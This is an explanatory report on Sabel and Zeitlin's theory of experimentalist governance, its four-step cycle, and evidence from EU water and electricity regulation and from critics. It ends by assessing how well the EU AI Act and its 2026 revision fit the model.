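# Experimentalist governance and its use in regulating AI

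## How experimentalist governance works

Experimentalist governance is a way of making public rules when nobody yet knows which rules will work. Officials set a broad, provisional goal and let regulators, agencies or firms pursue it in their own ways. They then compare the results and revise both the methods and the goal. Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School and Jonathan Zeitlin of the University of Amsterdam developed the account largely from the European Union, where they found the pattern in electricity, drug authorisation, food safety, employment policy and data privacy. More recent proposals would apply the same method to artificial intelligence.

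### The problem of the unknown goal

In a representative democracy, the legislature sets goals, has the administration carry them out, and checks whether it followed instructions. Voters in turn check the legislature. Political scientists call this the principal-agent model, in which a principal gives an order, an agent carries it out, and accountability means comparing the agent's performance with the order. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) point out in *Learning from Difference* that the principal must know the goal precisely enough to give clear instructions, or at least to recognise whether the agent's actions serve it. They argue that very often no one involved has so precise an idea of the goal, and that administrative lawyers on both sides of the Atlantic know this.

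For example, a legislature that orders a filter for every sewage works can check compliance by counting the filters. If it orders healthy rivers instead, the statute provides no test of health, which differs between an alpine stream and an estuary.

The remedy depends on why the legislature does not know the answer. It may simply be ignorant, meaning that someone outside government does know. A manufacturer, for example, may know how often a safety device fails and what a better one would cost. The legislature can then get the information through hearings, disclosure duties or delegation to experts. The principal-agent model can still apply in this case, because it requires only that one actor be able to survey the possible solutions, although Sabel and Zeitlin note that it may then be hard to tell who is the principal and who is the agent.

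Under uncertainty, nobody knows the answer, including the industry, so it cannot be learned through a hearing. The people involved find out what the problem is, and what would count as solving it, by working on it. Sabel explained this in an interview with Tony Ditta for a Harvard Kennedy School blog. Economists usually assume that people know what could happen and how likely each outcome is, so that learning means correcting the probabilities. Sabel has in mind something closer to "Knightian" uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which some possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone and nobody can say how likely the others are.

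Sabel's favourite illustration is the Chicago public school system. In 1989 fewer than half of its students were graduating, and everyone agreed that it was failing, but no one had a complete remedy. The state of Illinois passed control to local school councils, which hired new head teachers, who changed curricula and methods. Some of these head teachers rose into the district administration and saw that it could help schools by taking over budgeting and operations, leaving head teachers free to improve instruction. Graduation rates went up over the next three decades. This is a sympathetic account of a single city, with no comparison group, so it cannot establish that the method caused the improvement. It does show what uncertainty means here, since people found the useful division of labour between schools and district only after trying something else.

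### The four steps

Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, set out the method as a cycle of four steps.

The cycle begins when central and local bodies, together with outside stakeholders, provisionally agree on framework goals and ways to measure progress. A framework goal, such as full employment or "good" water quality, is a broad, revisable aim whose exact meaning the participants work out in practice. In another example, EU equality law requires employers to provide "reasonable accommodation" for workers with disabilities, and what is reasonable depends on the accommodations that people in different countries manage to provide. Without an agreed goal and measures, local bodies could still try different things, but they would have no common way to judge which had done better.

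Next, the bodies that carry out the framework goal, called local units, decide for themselves how to pursue it. A local unit may be a national ministry, a regulator, an agency or a firm. Local units need real discretion because if the centre prescribed one method for everyone, it would learn only how that method performs and would impose it on places where it does not fit.

In return for this freedom, the local units must report regularly on their performance and submit to peer review, in which others who face the same problem compare the unit's results with their own and question its choices. Without this step, the system is ordinary decentralisation, in which each unit keeps its lessons and failures to itself. Peer review is also the easiest step to fake. Sabel and Zeitlin concede that on its own it may be useless, since participants can take part only for show, doctor their figures or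 ignore the advice. Sabel and Zeitlin therefore rely on outside pressure, chiefly the penalty default, a threatened outcome so unattractive that the parties prefer to share information and work out a rule together.

Finally, the participants revise the goals, measures and decision-making procedures in light of the reviews. They may also admit newcomers whose views now seem indispensable. Without revision, the comparison only ranks the participants, and any mistake in the original goal becomes permanent. This step also distinguishes the method from ordinary policy evaluation, in which evaluators usually take the goal as given and assess whether the means achieved it. In the interview with Ditta, Sabel compared the attitude behind this step to the cord that any assembly-line worker can pull to stop production on spotting a defect. The stoppage starts a search for the root cause, which can lead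 to a redesign of the product.

Experimentalist governance is an experiment only in a loose sense. There are no control groups and no universal laws to discover, and the policy in operation is the trial. Unlike microbes in a laboratory experiment, the people who live under the policy can comment on it and suggest changes.

Sabel and Zeitlin stress that the four steps are functions that many different institutions can perform. In EU telecommunications, for instance, national regulators must circulate certain draft measures to one another and to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and must give reasons if they depart from its recommendations. In employment and social policy, governments agree on non-binding goals, write national action plans and review one another's experience, a procedure known as the Open Method of Coordination. The two arrangements have little in common legally,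 but in both, national bodies have to explain their choices to their counterparts. A single process can also perform several functions. A peer review, for example, may compare methods, expose a government to criticism at home and prompt a change of objectives. An organisation chart is therefore poor evidence of whether a regime is experimentalist, and one has to check whether someone actually carries out each of the four functions.

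### Two conditions and a different kind of accountability

Sabel and Zeitlin name two conditions that make the method possible and call them "arguably quite minimal". The first is strategic uncertainty, in which policy makers recognise that they do not know how to reach their goals, or cannot define them precisely in advance, and that their usual instincts (more market, more planning) will not guide them. The second is polyarchy, in which no single actor can impose its preferred solution without taking account of the others.

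These conditions matter because an actor who is sure of the answer has little reason to try several, and one strong enough to impose an answer has little reason to listen. When neither is true, bargaining over who gets what can, but need not, become a joint search for something that works. Strategic uncertainty depends partly on how actors see their situation, so a government that is mistakenly confident in its policy does not meet the condition, even if the facts are uncertain. Polyarchy can also obstruct the cycle at the start. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge in their 2011 paper that participants with sharply different views may never agree on a first framework goal, and that one powerful player may be able to veto goals even though it cannot dictate them.

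Experimentalist governance also complicates accountability, because a supervisor cannot judge an agency simply by its compliance with a rule that experience is going to change. Sabel and Zeitlin's answer is dynamic accountability, in which officials justify their choices to informed peers. They build on a study of EU policy implementation by Phedon Nicolaides and colleagues, who kept the principal-agent model but supposed that the principal had only a vague idea of its goals and could learn from its agents' deviations. Such an agent should have wide discretion, but in exchange it must show how it took account of the effects on others, explain its decisions adequately, and face challenge in court and preferably periodic review by peers, because only peers know enough to assess the explanation. A regulator may therefore depart from common practice if it can give its counterparts a good reason.

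Sabel and Zeitlin accept that the method, which relies on review by peers rather than voters, does not automatically produce democratic outcomes. They claim only that when a government has to defend its choice publicly against its neighbours' choices, opposition parties and civil society groups at home learn about the alternatives and can contest the official proposal with better arguments. Whether they do so depends on domestic politics.

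### Where the idea came from

The outlook comes from American pragmatism, the philosophy of Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey, which treats beliefs as provisional and corrects them through use. In 1997 Joshua Cohen and Sabel turned it into a model of democracy they called "directly-deliberative polyarchy". The system is deliberative because participants use argument to reopen settled practices, and direct because they argue from their own experience of concrete problems. It is a polyarchy because local units learn from, discipline and set goals for one another. Michael Dorf and Sabel applied related ideas to American government in a 1998 law review article, "A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism". Sabel and Zeitlin's 2007 paper, published in a journal in 2008, extended the argument to the EU and used the older name and "experimentalist governance" interchangeably. Their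 2012 handbook chapter, *Experimentalist governance*, presents it as a general response to volatility, with examples from American schools and child welfare as well as European regulation.

### One full cycle: the Water Framework Directive

European water law shows the whole cycle and has run long enough to have results. The EU adopted the Water Framework Directive in 2000, after years of negotiation between the Commission, the Parliament and the Council of national ministers, with industry and environmental groups actively involved. According to Sabel and Zeitlin, the directive replaced seven detailed directives from the 1970s, on subjects such as fish waters and dangerous substances, with a single framework. Member states were to achieve "good status" for their waters, both ecological and chemical, by 2015. The legislators left the authorities to develop the methods and values for assessing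 that status as they went along.

The member states are the local units. They draw up management plans and programmes of measures for each river basin, and report on them to the Commission. Much of the work of giving "good" a meaning fell to a body that the directive does not mention. National water directors, usually division heads in environment ministries, conceived the Common Implementation Strategy, and it began work in May 2001 with the Commission's agreement. It has three levels:

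- working groups, which prepare technical guidance, including indicators and values for "good" status;
- a Strategic Coordination Group of member state representatives, which the Commission chairs and which reviews the working groups' output; and
- the water directors themselves, who meet twice a year to steer the process.

The guidance draws on existing national practice. It is not binding, but the Commission and the member states can give parts of it legal force, as they did with the rules on national reporting. Its drafters expect to update these "living" documents. In its progress reports, the Commission scores the member states against benchmarks from the Strategy. The participants also review the Strategy's organisation every two years, and have rearranged its groups as a result.

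In 2007, eight years before the directive's target date, Sabel and Zeitlin offered it as an example of revision working well. They were judging procedure, and said in the same paper that they were describing institutions as their designers intended them. They added that the available evidence was too limited to assess effectiveness comprehensively.

The results since then have been poor. According to the European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters*, 39.6% of EU surface waters were in good or high ecological status in 2021, down from 42.4% in the previous round of plans. Finland and Hungary are missing from the later data, and without them the earlier figure would have been 40.5%, so the comparable decline is about one percentage point. In its 2024 assessment, the agency credited national measures with preventing further deterioration but found no overall improvement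 since the last cycle. The directive lets member states extend the 2015 deadline to 2027 at the latest, and the agency expected them to miss that date too at the current rate.

An even smaller share of surface waters, 29%, has good chemical status. Water must meet the standard for every listed substance to pass, and a few long-lived pollutants such as mercury account for most of the failures. The European Environment Agency calculated that 80% of surface waters would have good chemical status if these pollutants were left out. Water authorities can do little in the short term about mercury that is already there. The ecological results are harder to excuse, because the agency attributes them largely to dams, drainage, embankments and farm pollution, and calls on governments to carry out measures that the directive already provides for. This suggests that in many places the obstacle is now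 the cost of stopping the harm, or the reluctance of those who would have to pay, rather than uncertainty about what harms a river. Comparing results does not remove either obstacle. However, the figures do not show that fixed rules would have done better, because nobody can observe how the seven older directives would have performed over the same period.

The comparison also had gaps. For the 2024 assessment, the agency had data from only 19 of the 27 member states, although these accounted for 85% of surface water bodies.

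The EU has revised parts of the framework, with mixed motives. The law requires a review of the pollutant lists every six years, and updated lists entered into force on 11 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Water Framework Directive* page. They cover certain PFAS ("forever chemicals"), pesticides and pharmaceuticals, and the new rules address microplastics for the first time. This is close to how the model is meant to work, because new scientific advice changed the measures of "good". But the same revision also relaxed the rule against letting waters deteriorate, to ease "important economic activities". National governments had also weakened the update during negotiations. Euronews (2025) reported that the final text would permit up to ten times more pollution from medicines in groundwater than the Commission had proposed.

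The review of national performance has also changed. In November 2025 the Commission opened a "structured dialogue" on water that it plans to hold with every member state in turn. Germany was the first to conclude one, in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU and Germany pledge stronger controls on pollution, water scarcity amid crises* (2026). As described, the dialogue is between the centre and one local unit, so it only partly substitutes for review by peers.

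The directive itself may change too. When Jessika Roswall, the commissioner responsible for water, presented the EU's Water Resilience Strategy, she ruled out new legislation and called for better implementation of existing law, according to Water News Europe's *Revision Water Framework Directive*. In December 2025 the European Commission nevertheless announced a targeted revision, which it presented as part of a plan to secure supplies of critical raw materials, not as a response to the directive's disappointing results. Environmental groups lodged a complaint in September 2026, accusing the Commission of pressing ahead without enough evidence, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU faces complaint over plan to simplify more environmental laws* (2026). The accusation is serious for an experimentalist regime, because revision is supposed to follow from reviewed experience.

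The targeted revision may be dropped. Euractiv's *Von der Leyen songe à une nouvelle législation européenne sur l'eau* (2026) reports, citing sources, that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was considering a broader water law in its place after that summer's severe drought. The Commission would neither confirm nor deny this. After von der Leyen's annual policy speech on 16 September, EurEau (2026), the federation of European water services, welcomed a new European water initiative but was still waiting for the details.

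## Critics of the model and the evidence from European regulation

### Does central power do the real work?

Some political scientists believe that the "shadow of hierarchy" explains most of what experimentalist governance achieves. The term refers to the influence of a state that could take over rule-making if negotiation failed. In European water regulation, for example, everyone involved knows that the Commission can propose a stricter law when national authorities miss their targets.

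Scholars developed the idea to explain bargaining between governments, employers and trade unions. A government that cannot write good rules alone, perhaps because conditions change too fast, offers to put its authority behind whatever the other parties agree, provided they negotiate fairly and with the public interest in mind. They accept because they can estimate what the government would otherwise impose and expect to do better by negotiating. Adrienne Héritier, a leading proponent of this reading of the EU, argues that the authorities can take back the task of making rules if the other parties mismanage it.

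Sabel and Zeitlin accept that some EU procedures work this way. For example, European employers' associations and trade unions can negotiate agreements that the EU then turns into binding law. They did so only six times between 1992 and 2007. Both sides had to believe that the EU would otherwise legislate, and that they could strike a better bargain themselves.

If the rest of EU regulation works like this too, experimentalist governance is a better-informed form of hierarchy and would fail wherever no authority could step in. In *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?*, written for a symposium on Sabel and Zeitlin's work, Tanja Börzel (2012) asked whether the concept was distinct from existing ones and what effect it had on policy. Rangoni and Zeitlin (2021), in *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?*, count her among the scholars who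 expect the method to struggle with politicised issues that create clear winners and losers.

Sabel and Zeitlin's answer rests on the penalty default, an idea from contract law. When a contract does not cover some event, a court fills the gap with a default rule. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out that a less popular rule can be better than the one most parties would have chosen, which was then the standard view of the best default, if it makes one party reveal what it knows. Suppose a mill will stand idle unless a replacement part arrives on time. If the seller must compensate the buyer for every loss, the buyer has no reason to mention the risk. If the seller owes compensation only for losses it could foresee, the buyer has to explain the risk in advance, and the two can agree on terms that reflect it. The court can set such a default without knowing the best terms, as long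 as the informed party wants to escape the default and can do so easily.

Sabel and Zeitlin extend the idea of a penalty default from single contracts to continuing regulation, where even the best-informed party's knowledge soon goes out of date. They disagree with Héritier about how good the state's own solution would be. In her account, the state could produce a tolerable solution, and the parties negotiate to improve on it. Under a penalty default, the state's solution would be so unworkable that the prospect of it makes the parties cooperate.

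Both sides have applied their ideas to electricity. In 1998 the Commission set up the European Electricity Regulation Forum, known as the Florence forum, to deal with problems that arose as member states opened their electricity markets. It met twice a year and brought together national regulators, competition authorities, ministries, grid operators, power companies, traders, consumer groups and academics. They had to work out how to charge for sending electricity across borders and how to share the limited capacity of the links between national grids.

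When the talks stalled, the Commission periodically threatened to use its powers over antitrust, mergers and state aid. Burkhard Eberlein, who studied the forum, observed that obstructive participants could end up worse off under competition law than under a compromise. But competition law works case by case and after the event, so it can stop a company from abusing its position but cannot produce a charging system for a continental grid. Eberlein also rejected the idea that EU authorities could feasibly take over managing that grid. His evidence fits the penalty default better than Héritier's account, although he described the threat as a shadow of hierarchy.

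Later events support the critics more. The forum's participants agreed in principle to compensate grid operators for carrying other countries' electricity, but Rangoni and Zeitlin acknowledge that the scheme remained deadlocked until the Commission began to legislate. A 2003 law then also set up a committee of member state representatives, which could impose binding rules by qualified majority if the forum failed to agree. Since 2019, the Commission and the EU's agency for energy regulators have been able to settle some disputes when governments or national regulators cannot agree unanimously. Sabel and Zeitlin also class the 2003 committee as a penalty default, but a committee that can write usable rules looks much like the capable state in Héritier's account. The forum may have begun under a penalty default and moved into the shadow of hierarchy as the EU acquired more powers.

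A threat can also make people withdraw instead of sharing what they know. The EU's medicines agency could arbitrate when one country objected to a drug that another had approved, but it very rarely had to. Sabel and Zeitlin report two scholars' explanations. Kelemen concluded that the threat of arbitration was enough to make governments accept one another's approvals. Feick argued that companies often withdrew their applications when a country objected, because they did not want a delay or an adverse ruling. If Feick is right, the threat prevented the debate between regulators that it was supposed to encourage.

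Both sides now accept that public authority matters. Rangoni and Zeitlin, citing Sabel and Zeitlin's 2012 reply to their critics, grant that the threat in EU cases is often a court judgment or a Commission decision, but deny that it dictates the solution, since governments and companies still have to find their own way of pursuing their aims within EU law. They also say that penalty defaults support many experimentalist arrangements but not all, and that private groups can sometimes create one, for instance by organising a consumer boycott. The remaining disagreement affects what an authority needs in practice. On Héritier's view it would need enough expertise to regulate the field itself, whereas on Sabel and Zeitlin's it would need only the power to make failure to agree very unpleasant.

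In *Uncertainty and Experimentalist Policymaking in Internal Market Regulation by the European Commission*, Rangoni (2016) compared the rival explanations across EU electricity and gas regulation. He found that the Commission turned to experimentalist methods when it was more uncertain, even where the shadow of hierarchy was weaker, which counts against Héritier. He found the same where power was less widely spread, which is hard to reconcile with Sabel and Zeitlin's view that polyarchy is a condition of the method.

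### Does the method end once it succeeds?

If the method depends on uncertainty, it may make itself unnecessary by reducing that uncertainty. In 2010, Eberlein drew roughly this conclusion from the electricity forum. At first, he argued, the technical problems were new and regulators relied heavily on industry expertise, so everyone had reason to compare and deliberate. Once the participants had found workable solutions and put them into law, they could see more easily who would gain or lose from the next proposal. Joint problem-solving then gave way to conflict over money, which calls for enforceable rules. Eberlein expected new problems, such as managing renewable power, to keep the method in use, but he thought participants would have a clearer idea of where to look and would need it less.

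Rangoni and Zeitlin set out four pathways that a regime might follow:

- reversion to hierarchy, in which the participants solve the problem and go back to enforcing fixed rules;
- "stumbling back", in which they return to fixed rules, run into unforeseen problems and start experimenting again;
- nested experimentalism, in which each solution raises a narrower question for the next round; and
- a multipurpose architecture, in which they decide that uncertainty pervades the whole field and create standing arrangements for review and revision.

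They then traced EU electricity rules from the late 1990s to 2019, using official documents and 25 interviews. Their best evidence concerns the links between national grids, where demand for capacity exceeded supply. Grid operators had rationed this capacity by long-term contract, by order of application or in proportion to requests. The Commission, energy traders and the more liberalised countries wanted auctions. Germany, France and Italy resisted because the old methods protected their incumbent companies. The participants in the forum compared experiences, including auctions then being set up on the Spanish-French border, and agreed on auctions. The EU made them binding in 2003.

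The next question was what kind of auction to use. Most borders had "explicit" auctions, in which traders bought transmission capacity separately from the electricity itself. Spain and the Nordic countries sold the two together in "implicit" auctions, which were better in theory but seemed to need a single electricity exchange. National exchanges opposed a merger that would have abolished them, and nobody knew whether implicit auctions could work with separate exchanges. The Commission organised voluntary regional trials. France, Belgium and the Netherlands linked their markets while keeping separate exchanges, and by 2007 most regions were moving towards the same arrangement. Eurelectric, the power industry's association, publicly reversed its preference for explicit auctions.

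The next choice was how closely to link the exchanges. Under "volume coupling", a common calculation determined how much electricity would flow across the border, and each exchange set its own prices. Under "price coupling", one algorithm calculated flows and prices together. Germany favoured volume coupling, the looser version, and tried it with Denmark. The system twice failed to launch, and then produced economically incoherent results. An expert group recommended price coupling for the whole EU in 2009, and the question has not come up again. The EU energy regulators' agency estimates the annual benefit at about €1 billion. Here people did change their minds because of what happened elsewhere, and each answer led to a narrower question, as nested experimentalism predicts.

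The evidence on cross-border charges, Eberlein's main case, is weaker. Rangoni and Zeitlin argue that experimentalism never declined there, because the 2003 law required a review within three years and the regulators' agency later had to report every year. But many ordinary laws require reviews, so the requirement shows little unless someone acts on the results. The agency recommended a new framework in 2013, and the Commission had still not adopted one when Rangoni and Zeitlin wrote. They attribute this to satisfaction with the existing scheme, which moves only about €200 million a year, and to more urgent problems that the EU was tackling through other rules. But this also fits Eberlein's prediction of a workable solution that few people want to reopen. In his 2016 thesis, Rangoni himself classified policymaking on electricity charges from the mid-2000s onwards as hierarchical.

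For the multipurpose architecture, Rangoni and Zeitlin point to committees created between 2015 and 2017 to monitor the detailed technical rules for the grid and suggest amendments. The committees had discussed changes and issued guidance on how to make them, but had not yet produced any amendments. The agency's director said it was too soon and that the participants were waiting to propose several amendments together.

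Rangoni's other work suggests that no single pathway describes the whole field. *Architecture and policy-making* (Rangoni 2019) found that strategic uncertainty rises and falls in cycles, and that officials can use the same procedures in a more experimentalist or a more hierarchical way. His thesis shows that, from the mid-2000s, policymaking on scarce grid capacity was experimentalist in electricity and hierarchical in gas, while on network charges it was the other way round. *EU Experimentalist Governance in Times of Crisis* (2016) argues that EU decision-making in many fields kept its experimentalist architecture after the eurozone crisis. But officials can use such an architecture to give orders, so its survival is limited evidence that policymaking remained experimentalist.

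Telecommunications, one of Sabel and Zeitlin's original examples, is a weaker case of experimentalist governance than electricity, because the Commission steered national regulators from above and companies and consumer groups had no privileged part in decisions. *Balancing experimentalist and hierarchical governance in European Union electricity and telecommunications regulation* (Mathieu and Rangoni, 2019) explains such differences by the degree of uncertainty and how the participants' preferences align. Politics therefore helps determine how far a sector adopts the method, as critics had argued.

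Zeitlin, who helped create the theory, co-wrote the 2021 test of whether experimentalist governance lasts with Rangoni, who thanked Sabel in his thesis for inspiration. Their choice of case was fair, since they re-examined a critic's own example in a field full of conflict over money. But deciding whether a review clause or a committee counts as experimentalist takes judgement, and no independent researcher made those judgements.

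### Do governments learn from it, and is it democratic?

The Open Method of Coordination is a hard test of whether comparison alone changes policy, because its guidelines are not binding. EU leaders adopted it as a general tool at the Lisbon summit in March 2000, and it spread from employment to social inclusion, pensions, research and education. It was stronger in employment policy, which had numerical targets and formal recommendations to governments, than in some other fields, which had little more than scoreboards and exchanges of good practice.

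By 2005 member states had made limited progress towards the Lisbon targets. The new Commission proposed to replace much of the mutual review with separate dialogues between itself and each government, and it has since done the same in water policy. Missed targets do not prove that governments learned nothing, because employment and growth also depend on many other things. For evidence of how well the method worked, Sabel and Zeitlin cite work by Zeitlin himself and Philippe Pochet, so this is again not an independent assessment.

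Smismans independently studied a related arrangement, the EU's information agency for workplace safety in Bilbao, which Sabel and Zeitlin discuss at length. One interviewee told him that national representatives were "hardly interested in the reports of the other Member States" and mainly wanted the agency to describe their own country correctly. Governments were also reluctant to report bad implementation because they feared the Commission would use the information against them in court. This is a serious problem for the model, because the threat that makes governments take part can also make them hide the failures that others would learn from. Smismans still thought that comparison could work better if governments had to report annually against public targets.

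Peer review is probably more instructive when failure shows quickly and is hard to dispute. The electricity trials had this advantage over employment policy, since prices soon stop making sense when a link between two markets fails. A training scheme may take years to show results, and a government can always blame the economy for poor ones.

Sabel and Zeitlin left open the question of how effective experimentalist governance is. Nine years later, Rangoni found that most research still traced where experimentalist institutions had appeared and paid much less attention to how they worked in practice.

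Even if officials learn from one another, voters may have little say in what those officials decide. Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, argued that no one can judge the method's contribution to democracy without paying more systematic attention to representation. Regulators and experts who compare results may know a great deal about the problem, but citizens did not elect and cannot remove them. *New Governance fatigue?*, which uses the Open Method as its case study, makes the sharper criticism that the wider family of "new governance" ideas conceals the administrative state and suppresses political conflict.

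Sabel and Zeitlin reply that experts who criticise one another in public weaken the claim that any expert's word is final, and that the comparison gives domestic opponents better arguments. This works only if the disagreement is public. At the medicines agency, outside critics complained that very little regulatory information was available, and seven members of a scientific committee there asked the European Parliament to have minority opinions published. But when the Commission tried in 2005 to narrow the Lisbon strategy to growth and jobs, social organisations campaigned against it with support from the Parliament and several governments, and EU leaders restored the social goals. Organised groups can evidently use the process, but this does not answer Fossum's point about citizens who belong to no such group.

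The method may also favour markets. In electricity, participants kept revising how to auction capacity, but in Rangoni and Zeitlin's account they never reconsidered the goal of an integrated, competitive market. The Commission's chief threat was competition law, which also favours competitive markets. The bias is not inevitable, since the social goals were restored, but that took a political campaign.

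Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues also studied legitimacy by asking citizens which procedures they would accept. In June 2020, in *Governance Reforms and Public Acceptance of Regulatory Decisions*, they surveyed 9,022 people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden about the authorisation of pesticides. Each respondent saw three pairs of procedures with randomly combined features, chose one from each pair and rated both. The randomisation let the researchers estimate how much each feature changed support.

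Monitoring a pesticide after approval, with the option of withdrawing it, raised support the most, by 22.1 percentage points. Considering all relevant studies, instead of only the manufacturer's, added 15.2 points. Taking account of small and organic farmers added 7.7, and a joint decision by EU and national authorities added 6.1 compared with a purely national one. An estimated 72.3% of respondents would support a procedure with all four features, or 64.7% if it raised food prices by 3%. The most popular feature is also the most experimentalist, since it allows regulators to revise a decision based on experience.

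The second experiment concerned glyphosate, a widely used and controversial weedkiller. Respondents said whether farmers should be allowed to use it. They then saw one of the procedures they had rated most highly and said whether they would accept the opposite decision if it came from that procedure. In *EU pesticides regulation*, Zeitlin, Weimer and colleagues (2021) report that the odds of accepting an unwanted decision were 2.33 times higher under a procedure that respondents supported. If 30% of people would otherwise accept such a decision, about 50% would accept it under a procedure they supported.

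This result is less secure than the finding about individual features. The researchers compared respondents who supported their highest-rated procedure with others who were lukewarm about theirs or opposed it, without randomly assigning people to procedures they liked or disliked. People who trust regulators may be more inclined to support any procedure and to accept its decisions. The question was also hypothetical, and a farmer or an environmental campaigner might react differently to a real ban or approval. Neither experiment measured whether the preferred procedure would regulate pesticides better.

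## Proposals to regulate AI this way, and what is already in law

### The AI Act and the "Brussels effect"

Many supporters of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, hoped it would set the global standard through the "Brussels effect", Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world. Companies that want to sell in the EU's large market may apply its standards everywhere, because separate versions cost more, and other governments may copy the law. Both happened with EU data protection law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, argues that the AI Act is unlikely to repeat this and that experimentalist governance describes the Act better.

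His main evidence is that the Act settles little. It bans a few practices outright (Article 5) and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI (Article 50), but most of the rest is procedure. A company that sells a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage its risks (Article 9), but it has considerable freedom in how it does this and largely certifies its own compliance (Article 43). European standards organisations are supposed to supply the technical detail later.

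The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Legislators added these rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also test them, reduce the risks they find and track serious incidents (Article 55). Crum sees the two regimes as rival strategies, one of which may eventually dominate.

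This stretches the idea of an experiment, because the two regimes cover different things and Crum concedes that legislators may not have set up the contest on purpose. Leaving gaps in a law is ordinary delegation, and becomes experimentalist only if someone compares how different bodies have filled the gaps and revises the law accordingly.

Crum also sees little reason to expect a single worldwide standard, because customers can replace one AI model with another fairly easily and companies can adapt their products to each country. Governments can try different rules and learn from one another. This applies the experimentalist model to relations between jurisdictions, where there is no central rule-maker. Sabel and Zeitlin's EU cases do have a centre, which helps set the framework goals and can require reports. Nobody can make the United States or China explain its results to the EU, so comparison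 between them depends on goodwill. Crum treats the statement from the February 2025 Paris AI summit as a sign of shared goals, but also reports that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it.

### How the Act compares with the four steps

The EU's AI Act starts with a suitable framework goal, set out in Article 1, of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Its measures of progress are less satisfactory. Schrepel's *Adaptive Regulation* assessed eight recent EU digital laws on 14 features that help a law adapt, and found that only two, including the AI Act, had a full set of indicators for judging how well they work. The indicators he lists from Article 112 include the resources of national enforcers, the penalties they impose, the number of small firms entering the market and the state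 of technical standards. These mostly show whether the regulatory system is operating, and do not show whether fewer people are unfairly refused a job or a loan.

The Act gives local units discretion. Companies choose how to manage risks, and national market surveillance authorities decide whether a system on sale is dangerous (Article 74). Companies must document and justify their choices, which resembles dynamic accountability, but they answer to an authority rather than to peers who have faced the same problem.

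The AI Act's weakest step is comparing results between member states. National authorities must report every year on their regulatory sandboxes (Article 57), and the Commission must publish annual reports on police use of real-time biometric identification (Article 5). These reports inform EU bodies and the public, but the reporting rules do not require a Spanish regulator to defend its results to a Danish one. Member states meet in the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which could organise peer reviews of this kind.

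The Act's provisions for revision are much stronger. The Commission must review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and many other parts of the Act every four years (Article 112). It can amend the annexes itself, but changing a core definition requires new legislation. The Board may recommend amendments (Article 66). But Schrepel points out that only the Commission can formally start a revision, so a national regulator that finds a fault in the Act cannot force one.

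The code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to the full cycle. Under Article 56, as adopted in 2024, the AI Office can invite developers, national authorities, academics and civil society groups to help write it. The AI Office is also supposed to get regular reports from signatories on their actions and the results, and to encourage updates to the code. The Commission could impose common rules if the code was not ready by August 2025, a threat much like those it used in electricity regulation, and the drafters finished in July 2025. Companies that do not sign can use other methods, as long as they show that these are adequate to comply with the law. However, Article 56 does not require companies to examine one another's results.

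### Did experience or politics drive the first revision?

The EU has already revised the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry group.

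The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the changes to practical problems. Technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that were to supervise and certify systems, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament backed a delay in March 2026 because it wanted guidance and standards to be ready first. The vote was 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

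Legislators had learned that preparations were behind schedule. This was a reasonable ground for delaying the high-risk rules, since companies would otherwise have had to comply without the standards meant to guide them. But the experimentalist model requires evidence about whether the rules work. The high-risk rules had not yet applied to anyone, so nobody could compare how companies had met them or tell whether they had prevented harm.

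Political pressure also played a part. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum opens with competitiveness and lighter regulatory burdens. Months before the formal proposal, Crum reported that the Commission was considering pausing the Act because of pressure from the Trump administration and similar signals from European companies and politicians. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) compares the delay to two decades of financial regulation, in which governments repeatedly tightened rules and then loosened them, a pattern that can repeat many times without anyone learning much.

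The amendments also weakened a duty that was already in force. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this. Legislators cited the experience of "stakeholders" and data on the burden for smaller companies. This evidence is relevant to how burdensome the duty was, but it doesn't show whether better-trained staff made better decisions.

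A new ban looks more like the revision that Sabel and Zeitlin describe than the delay does, since missed deadlines and political pressure better explain the delay. The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Experience of harm explains it fairly well, because the Act's list of banned practices was already subject to annual review and the European Union justified the addition by the spread of such systems since 2024. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The supplier of a general image generator can avoid it by having "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. What counts as adequate depends partly on the best methods then available, which leaves room for learning.

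### Regulatory sandboxes

*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) lists regulatory sandboxes among the Act's instruments for learning. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under agreed and often relaxed conditions. The Act requires every member state to provide at least one for AI. A company submits a test plan, tests its system under the national authority's supervision and receives an exit report, which it can use as evidence of compliance. The company is exempt from administrative fines during the trial but remains liable for any harm to others.

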